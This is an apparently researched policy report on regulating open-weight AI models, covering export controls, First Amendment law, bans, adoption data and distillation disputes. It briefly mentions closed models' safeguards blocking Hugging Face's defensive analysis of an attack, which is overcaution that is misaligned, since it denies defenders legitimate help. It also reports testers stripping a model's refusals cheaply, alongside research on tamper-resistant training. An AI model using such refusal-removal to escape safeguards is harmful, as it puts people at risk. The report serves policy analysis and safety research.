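On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence to export the weights and private core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
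- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten in public evaluations, which may rank overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety or training efficiency.

No released Chinese model appears to meet the compute test, since the largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four meet the parameter test, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. ChinaTalk notes that developers could avoid the parameter test by building slightly smaller models.

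The ranking test is the broadest, but it works poorly for open weights. Testing organisations normally rank a model after its release, and the draft doesn't cover technology that is already public. On a literal reading, a developer that publishes its weights on the first day is exempt before anyone can rank the model. A developer that first offers the model as a hosted service could enter the top ten and then need a licence to publish the weights. ChinaTalk also thinks companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final.

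Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the commerce ministry said China's draft would not restrict services reached through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order of June did the opposite, restricting hosted models under regulations that exempted published weights.

Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters have had to register covered transfers in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now.

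### Are weights speech?

A US law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. If weights aren't speech, the government needs only a reasonable basis for regulating them. If they are speech and the law targets their content, it must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Courts apply an intermediate test when a law targets what something does but also restricts expression.

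One argument for strong protection comes from an essay in Lawfare, which describes language models as models of expressive activity and concludes that they have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech. The essay accepts that governments can still regulate AI systems. Researchers also study published weights, so a release can communicate a scientific result as well as supply a tool.

Rozenshtein (2024) takes the other side in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function primarily as instructions for a machine. A human reader can learn almost nothing from DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion numbers. Being unreadable can't settle the question alone, because nobody reads the numbers in a digital music file either, and music is protected speech. But a music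 file plays the same performance every time, while a model's output depends on what the user asks for and may be something the developer never thought of.

#### The encryption cases

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States controlled the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one. It held that the source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. The scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions and did not provide for review by a judge.

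The Bernstein ruling is weaker support for open weights than people sometimes suggest. The panel limited it to source code, and the appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the rules before that rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also found that encryption source code was protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said that what the code can do could justify regulating it.

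*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the same reasoning to weights, arguing that a law may restrict their transmission because they enable dangerous abilities. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is much more expressive than weights.

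Courts would probably judge such a law by the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains that under this test a law must be within the government's powers, further an important interest, have an aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than is essential.

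Suppose Congress banned publishing models that could take over the control system of a power station. A developer challenging the ban would do better to attack its effectiveness than its aim, which would be important and unrelated to any message. The developer could show, for example, that an equally capable Chinese model was already available, so the ban would restrict American publication without keeping the ability from attackers. A ban on all models above 10²⁶ FLOP would be harder to defend, since it would cover harmless models too.

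#### Safeguards for a licence

Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. A government that includes them from the start doesn't risk losing the whole scheme if a court later decides that weights are speech.

Earlier cases on licensing speech indicate what such protections require. The leading one, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. For weights, these cases suggest published criteria for approval, a short deadline for the decision, and quick court review in which the government must justify a refusal. For example, a regulator could have 30 days to test a model against a published list of dangerous abilities, after which the developer could publish the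 weights unless the regulator had gone to court.

Existing export law falls short of this. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. In June the department imposed a licence requirement in an unpublished letter that gave no reasons. The Senate draft on blocking unsafe releases is better in one respect, because it allows a court challenge.

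The law protects research papers much more clearly than weights. If articles explaining how to train a dangerous model also required a licence, the government would need evidence of an imminent threat to national security each time it refused one. The limits on publishing methods that some supporters of compute caps propose would therefore be legally riskier than limits on publishing weights.

### What a ban would require

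*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. Congress would have to make several choices, and each one determines how much enforcement the ban needs.

The law would first have to identify the banned models. A list of names is simple but easy to evade. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 151,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, so a ban on Qwen would have to cover altered and renamed versions. Websites can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The law could instead use a compute or capability test, but someone would then have to estimate each model's compute or test its capabilities.

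Congress would also have to decide which acts to forbid:

- *Publishing* covers the developer and is the easiest to enforce at home, but it does nothing about foreign laboratories.
- *Distributing* adds sites like Hugging Face, which can take down files. Users could still turn to foreign sites or file-sharing networks unless internet providers blocked those too.
- *Selling access* covers clouds and other commercial hosts. They are few, and most would comply.
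- *Downloading or using* covers everyone, including people running a model at home, whom the government has no practical way of finding.

The most workable version would therefore forbid American companies to publish, distribute or host the models. Private use would be largely unaffected, but companies would lose lawful uses along with harmful ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack. It finished the work with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. An essay in Lawfare cites this among its reasons for opposing an outright ban on foreign open-weight models, and adds that running the model itself let Hugging Face keep sensitive data in-house. A ban would at least need exceptions for defenders, and somebody would have to check who qualified.

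### Measures against foreign weights

An American ban on publishing doesn't bind laboratories in China, which produce many of the most widely used open models. The U.S. government has considered several indirect measures, most of which restrict what American companies may do with a foreign laboratory or its products.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) relays an Axios report that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List in 2025. The article overstates the effect of a listing when it says this would effectively bar American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence. The list restricts exports *to* a company, and downloading a public file doesn't send the company anything.

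The department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, when its name was Zhipu, but an American company could still use its GLM-5.2 model in July 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns, however, that businesses can violate export rules in how they interact with Chinese models. An obvious example would be sending controlled technical data to a laboratory's hosted service, which a business can avoid by running the weights on its own servers.

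Sanctions go further, because they can freeze a company's assets and forbid almost all dealings with it. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese companies that steal American intellectual property through distillation. But such sanctions usually rest on an emergency-powers statute that doesn't let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". Judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked an order against TikTok. If weights qualify as informational materials, sanctions might stop Americans from paying a laboratory but not from downloading its models.

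An import ban under the same statute would have the same weakness. Congress could avoid that weakness by passing a new law, but courts have also recognised a right to receive information from abroad, so the new law would raise the First Amendment question again.

The government has much more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Lawfare reports that the annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. The Pentagon can enforce a rule like this even on downloaded copies, because it can inspect its own computers.

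The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly to discourage it, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker (2026). Such a rule could cover models that companies run on their own servers, although enforcement would depend on honest reporting. David Friedberg, a host of the *All-In* podcast, objects that labelling open models would help create a regulated monopoly for closed ones.

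| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on use of a downloaded model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Bringing a foreign model into the country | Could forbid downloading; hard to enforce on individuals | A Senate bill of January 2025 proposed one; not law |
| Entity listing | Exports to the laboratory | None directly | Z.ai listed in January 2025; others considered that year |
| Sanctions | Payments and other dealings | Disputed | Threatened in July 2026 |
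| Procurement rule | The government's own use | Strong within the agency | Pentagon rule on DeepSeek enacted |
| Disclosure rule | Use without disclosure | Discourages use by companies | Under discussion in November 2026 |
| Official warnings | Nothing | May discourage use | Bill advancing in Congress in September 2026 |

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the bill in the last row, which would also promote American open models.

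### Three proposals for open releases

After administration officials suggested that restrictions on Chinese models were coming, Nvidia organised an open letter, dated 24 July 2026, in defence of open weights. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counts 77 signatories and summarises their request as a call to avoid broad or premature restrictions. The signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla, argue that open-weight models support innovation, competition, customers' control over their own systems, and national independence in technology. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, while Anthropic did not.

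In his own statement, published on 27 July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, he wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety testing for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

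Masnick considers the statement a ban in disguise, because it opposes prohibition while seeking to restrict what makes open models good. He also notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Both camps have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on.

The practical disagreement is over whether the government can block the release of a model that fails a test. If it can, the test works as a publication licence for the most capable open models; otherwise the developer still decides. A closed model that failed it might still launch with stronger filters on its host's servers, so the same rule would burden open-weight developers more. Supporters can answer that the risks are unequal too, because only a closed model's host can correct a mistake after release.

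Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* accepts that there are valid questions about Chinese models in certain infrastructure, but its greater concern is the government favouring one way of building AI over another.

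The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes offering AI laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for more open releases. American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Because laboratories could decline, the proposal avoids most of the constitutional difficulty of forcing a company to publish.

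The institute acknowledges that the released models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. It believes some models meet all these conditions, but the range is narrow. The choice of when to publish narrows it further. The institute cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held generally, a laboratory that waited a year to publish a model would release a weaker one than developers could already download from China. If it published sooner, the model would be closer to the frontier and more likely to have cyber abilities that an independent evaluator would refuse to approve.

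## What remains of a limit once weights have been copied?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a new limit has to work through those who hold copies or supply them to others. Some are large companies that a court can easily reach, and others are individuals whom nobody can identify.

### From publication to private use

Weights spread in roughly six steps, which overlap in practice:

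1. *Publication.* The developer uploads the files. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, a rule against publishing them had only one company to bind.
2. *Mirrors.* Other people copy the files to their own accounts and to other sites, such as ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. A government can order sites in its own jurisdiction to delete the files, but needs other governments' help with the rest.
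3. *Compressed versions.* Volunteers store the weights at lower precision, so that they take up less memory, and upload the result as new files. A download site can still receive an order, but it now has to recognise files that don't match the original's digital fingerprint.
4. *Fine-tuned descendants.* Companies and hobbyists train the model further and may give it a new name. A rule can bind a company that sells the result, provided regulators know which model the company started from.
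5. *Commercial hosting.* Cloud companies run the model for paying customers. They have offices, contracts and logs, which makes them the easiest party to bind after publication.
6. *Private use.* A company or an individual runs a copy on their own machines. A regulator can ask a company which models it uses and inspect its records. It has no practical way to do this with people at home.

### What the adoption figures count

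*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 these models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American ones for 723 million and European ones for 163 million.

The download total doesn't measure how many users or copies a model has, because these figures count any request for a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches a model once and copies it to a thousand of its own machines adds one.

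Download counts also depend heavily on which models and sites someone includes. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's models, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. The Alibaba figure appears to come from the company, although *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, credits it to Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in February, and at that rate the total for six months would be about 920 million. Alibaba may be counting more kinds of model or more sites, so its figure is a poor basis for comparison with Google and Meta.

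Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models account for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads, while Lambert and Brand's figures imply 56 percent. The shares probably differ because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators, search tools and other models that don't write text.

Most downloads are of small models. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarises a Hugging Face report in which, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1 percent. The models that compute thresholds are meant to catch are probably almost all in this last group.

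Derivatives, which are models made from another model, are a better sign that people are building on the weights. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. They excluded copies that were only repackaged and relied on a tag in which uploaders name the parent model, so their count misses untagged derivatives. Hugging Face found that people add 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, according to Constellation Research (2026). Hugging Face counted about 151,000 Qwen derivatives in total, about half the 300,000 that Alibaba claims.

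#### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American service that passes requests to many open and closed models and publishes figures on their use. Three of these figures look similar but measure different things.

Lambert and Brand had data on the ten most-used open models each month. Among these, Chinese models handled 72.7 percent of tokens in January 2026. The data include no closed models, so they can't be used to compare open models with closed ones.

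Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks all models on OpenRouter, regardless of where requests come from. In August, eight of the top ten by tokens were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. These counts don't measure the models' share of traffic.

The third figure covers only requests from the United States. Uren (2026) reports in Lawfare that 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This is a poor guide to American AI use as a whole, because people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly never pass through OpenRouter, and its customers are developers who have already chosen a service that makes switching to a cheaper model easy.

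#### Papers and surveys

Research papers offer a check that doesn't depend on downloads or routed traffic. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined studies of language models and found that, among those using a single model family, 22 percent used Qwen, about half of all the open-weight choices. Only 0.7 percent used OpenAI's gpt-oss. Chinese models together made up about 60 percent of open-weight use. Academics have unusual needs, such as access to a model's internal workings, so these figures are weak evidence about business use.

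In Mozilla's survey of developers, run with the research firm SlashData, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production, meaning actual use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

#### What the figures miss

None of these sources can measure private use well. Download counts don't show how often a copy runs or how many more copies a company has made. A cloud provider may serve thousands of customers from its own stored copy. OpenRouter never receives requests that a company sends to a model on its own servers or to a cloud provider it contracts with directly. The figures are therefore most complete for the use that a government could most easily regulate.

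### The House investigation

The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) examined private use more closely by asking companies directly. They began in April and published a report on 20 November, based partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports Airbnb's disclosure that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support on infrastructure owned by American service providers. Each day, one assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Hugging Face could have counted only a handful of downloads for all of this use.

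DoorDash counted 25 approved Chinese model families in more than trivial use, which it defined as spending $5,000 or more on running them. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months to replace. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so a rule on payments or contracts with these developers would not have affected either company's use.

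Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Without that discovery, Cursor's customers could not have known that a restriction on Moonshot's models might affect them.

The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so we can't tell from the three cases how common such use is. But the cases do show that a government can find out about private use by established companies, at least by asking. All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, reasons the committees found easy to understand. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when customers buy access from a host.

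Uren finds the report less convincing on security, because its warning that ordinary tests may miss problems could apply to any AI system. He also points out that DoorDash already treats model outputs as untrusted and checks the files' fingerprints. By contrast, Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, predicts in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that firms and utilities will ignore security to save money.

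The investigation may have changed Cursor's behaviour without any new law. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, Cursor's owner, develops the Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

### Hardware as a remaining barrier

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it well. Global Times gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up 4 bits, or half a byte:

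2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten chips. That leaves almost no memory for the text the model is processing, so an operator would more likely use two standard servers with eight chips each. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting sixteen chips costs $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year.

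| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | 141-gigabyte chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | about 60 GB | 1 |
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | none; a good laptop is enough |

Users can run the model on less hardware by keeping most of the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower, or by compressing the model further and accepting worse answers. Someone who needs the model for a weekend can rent the sixteen chips for about $1,500. These sums are small for a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

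Hardware also becomes a weaker barrier as small models improve. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open ones that could run on a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500. The open models performed as well as the best closed models had six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the lag could be longer in practical use.

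Today's largest models are too big for gaming cards. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and Kimi K3 has 44 times as many. Home users instead get newer, smaller models with similar scores. A rule that restricts the large model therefore doesn't keep its abilities from them unless it also covers its smaller successors.

A more recent comparison from Mozilla found that in September 2026 the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that runs on a single GPU scored 23 points below. Points on an index don't convert directly into months, so these figures can't confirm that Epoch AI's estimate still holds. They do suggest that models that run on one GPU are considerably less capable than the best ones.

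The users who depend on hosts are mainly those who want the strongest open models but can't afford to run them. They include most individuals, many start-ups and researchers, and larger companies that would rather not manage their own servers. Mozilla found that 27 percent of developers named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, more than any other problem. Rules for hosts can affect all of these users, but they have much less effect on governments and large companies with their own data centres, and almost none on people who are content with a small model.

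### Duties for hosts and download sites

A law could require hosts to identify customers and filter requests, for particular models or for every model above some capability level. The filters would work even if the weights had no safeguards. Hosts in other countries could offer the same models without those checks, though customers with sensitive data might hesitate to use those hosts.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes a milder approach. The Commerce Department would set out best practices for cloud companies testing models from untrusted developers, and would publish an assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Copies of an open-weight model would already be circulating by then, but most hosts could still see the assessment before putting the model into regular service.

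Download sites have less information about users than hosts do, but they control access to models, and downloads are highly concentrated. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its 200 most popular models account for 49.6 percent of downloads. A regulator that required checks on a few hundred models would cover about half of the site's downloads without examining the other two million models. But a dangerous model need not be popular, and someone determined to get one will look beyond the top 200.

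A site could also hold back a newly uploaded model while someone tests it, or require uploaders to name the parent model. Either would work better than searching for copies later, but an uploader could still lie about the parent or choose a foreign site.

The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee make twelve recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi K2.5 from such a list. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. This would extend an order, made public in October, that removed DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Rules like these can cover private copies, because a contractor that hides a model risks losing its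 contract. According to The Standard's *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*, the disclosure rule under discussion in the administration would apply to companies such as Airbnb.

### Can the weights themselves carry a limit?

If a model lacked a dangerous ability and nobody could cheaply add it, every copy would have the same limit, and no host or download site would have to enforce it. Most developers instead train their models to refuse dangerous requests. People with access to the weights can remove this training. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that others repackage each modified model 2.4 times on average, so copies persist even if the original disappears.

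The House committees give the example of an American AI developer that reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Z.ai model's safeguards at first refused about 95 percent of harmful requests. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, testers reduced the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent at an estimated cost of $4,400. That is a tiny fraction of the price of the hardware needed to run a large model.

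#### Testing for the worst case

Since attackers can remove a model's refusals, a developer that wants to know the risk of publishing the model has to test it without them. OpenAI did so before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI also trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity, and compared the results with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

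Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not advance the open frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The result of such a test can become outdated, because attackers can use better training methods on the same weights next year. The comparison with existing open models also allows risk to build up gradually. If ten developers each publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes, even though the total increase in danger is large. A fixed capability limit avoids this problem, but it may forbid one developer from publishing what anyone can already get from another.

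#### Removing the knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models by filtering their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the data, and others on data filtered to remove documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. To find these documents, the researchers searched for suspicious terms, then checked the matches with a small AI classifier. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computation.

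The filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about these threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can build a capability limit into published weights, but it has gaps. The attack used only about 0.05 percent as many tokens as the original training, and a well-funded attacker could use more. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may infer the missing facts from the data that remains. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so filtering does less to hinder an attacker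 who already has the right documents.

Filters also make mistakes, and a large model may learn a lot from the few harmful documents they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that directs what a model learns about a chosen subject into a separate group of weights, which are then deleted. On a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove, this method coped better with mislabelled documents than filtering did. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an earlier method that removes knowledge after training. The biology articles were a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the result shows that the technique can work but not that it would protect a frontier model.

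Cyberattack skills are probably harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of biological weapons. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous sits in a fairly small body of specialist literature, but the ability to find a flaw in a program comes largely from understanding programs, which is what customers pay a coding model for. Z.ai's model has therefore progressed in the field where data filtering helps least.

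A legislator could require developers to filter biology out of the training data for models whose weights will be published, and to test those models against attacks of a stated size. The law would have to specify how much resistance is required, such as withstanding a certain amount of further training, because nobody has shown that a model can withstand unlimited attack.

### What a late rule can still do

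If a government had decided in late September to act against the Z.ai model, copies would already have been spreading for about six weeks, since Global Times reported the launch of GLM-5.3, apparently the model in question, in mid-August. Z.ai presented the release as a way to make defensive abilities available to everyone, and any action would also have taken the model away from some defenders.

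The government could not have recalled the copies, and neither could the EU, despite its recall power. At most, the government could have asked download sites to remove the files, which would have made the model harder for casual users to find.

The government could also have made large-scale use more expensive by forbidding commercial hosts to offer the model. A host spreads the cost of its chips over many customers, so each pays only for the tokens they use. Without a host, a customer has to pay for whole servers, busy or idle. For a model the size of Kimi K3, sixteen rented chips would cost $768 a day under the earlier assumption, even if the customer sent only a few hundred requests. Most small customers would switch to another model, but attackers with one valuable target might well pay. A hosting ban therefore discourages mass use much more than use by a few determined people.

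A rule adopted after the weights are copied can also stop the developer's next release, if it can be enforced against the developer. This matters because users move on quickly. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's models handled 37.4 percent of the tokens among OpenRouter's ten leading open models in January 2025, and that none was in the top ten a year later. A published model with no successor loses most of its lawful users within a year or two, and defenders have time to fix the flaws it can be used to find. Its dangerous abilities remain, but only other people's fine-tuning can increase them.

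An American rule would seldom apply to the most important developers of open models. Wallstreetcn reports that in the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models. The US government could forbid an American company to publish such an adaptation, but the Chinese original would stay online. Only China could prevent the next Chinese model from being released, and its draft licensing rules are the closest it has come to a general power to do so.

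## Do limits on hosted models and chips slow open-weight developers?

American law can seldom bind a Chinese laboratory directly, but it can restrict two things the laboratory gets from American companies: answers from hosted models and time on advanced chips. Reports from late 2026 suggest that limits on both have begun to delay open-weight releases. Limits on hosted models can also help open-weight developers by giving users a reason to switch to their models.

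### Learning from a hosted model

A developer distils a hosted model by sending it many prompts, saving the answers, and training its own model to produce similar text. Distillation originally also copied the probabilities that the stronger model gives to each possible next token. Hosts don't reveal these probabilities, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so developers have to train on the text alone. Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*.

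Text from a hosted model is most useful when it includes the reasoning as well as the answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, that used worked solutions from hosted models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH is a harder set.

| What the small model was trained on | GSM8K score | MATH score |
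|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from a hosted model | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The gain on GSM8K is very large, but the model's starting score was so low that part of the gain probably came from learning to write out a solution at all. On MATH, the worked solutions added five points at most. Hosts can hide the full reasoning and show only a summary. This weakens distillation because summaries carry less information, but a model trained on summaries in the same experiments still improved.

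Developers use distilled answers mostly in the early part of post-training, before reinforcement learning. Beren (2026) explains why in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, drawing on experience at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils from other models. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use at that stage. But the model must succeed occasionally for there to be anything to reinforce, and training on distilled examples first helps it do so. Without them, a developer can have the model try each problem many times, train it on the correct attempts, and repeat, but this takes more computing power.

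### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese open-weight developers of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
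| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

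Anthropic identified the laboratories through internet addresses, information attached to the requests, and reports from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with all three laboratories. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* notes that none had replied by publication. Distillation also happens outside China. Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* cites Elon Musk's testimony that his company distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok.

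The White House made a more specific accusation on 22 July. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection.

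The dates make it unlikely that Fable accounts for much of K3's ability. Fable 5 was open to the public for three days in June and again from 1 July, which gave Moonshot about 18 days of ordinary access before it released K3 on 16 July. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute told Punto Informatico that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim. Moonshot could still have done a small amount of late training on Fable's answers, or made heavier use of older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

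*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not publicly answered Kratsios by 23 July. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, reports that the company told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot thereby disputed where the performance came from without quite denying that it had distilled anything.

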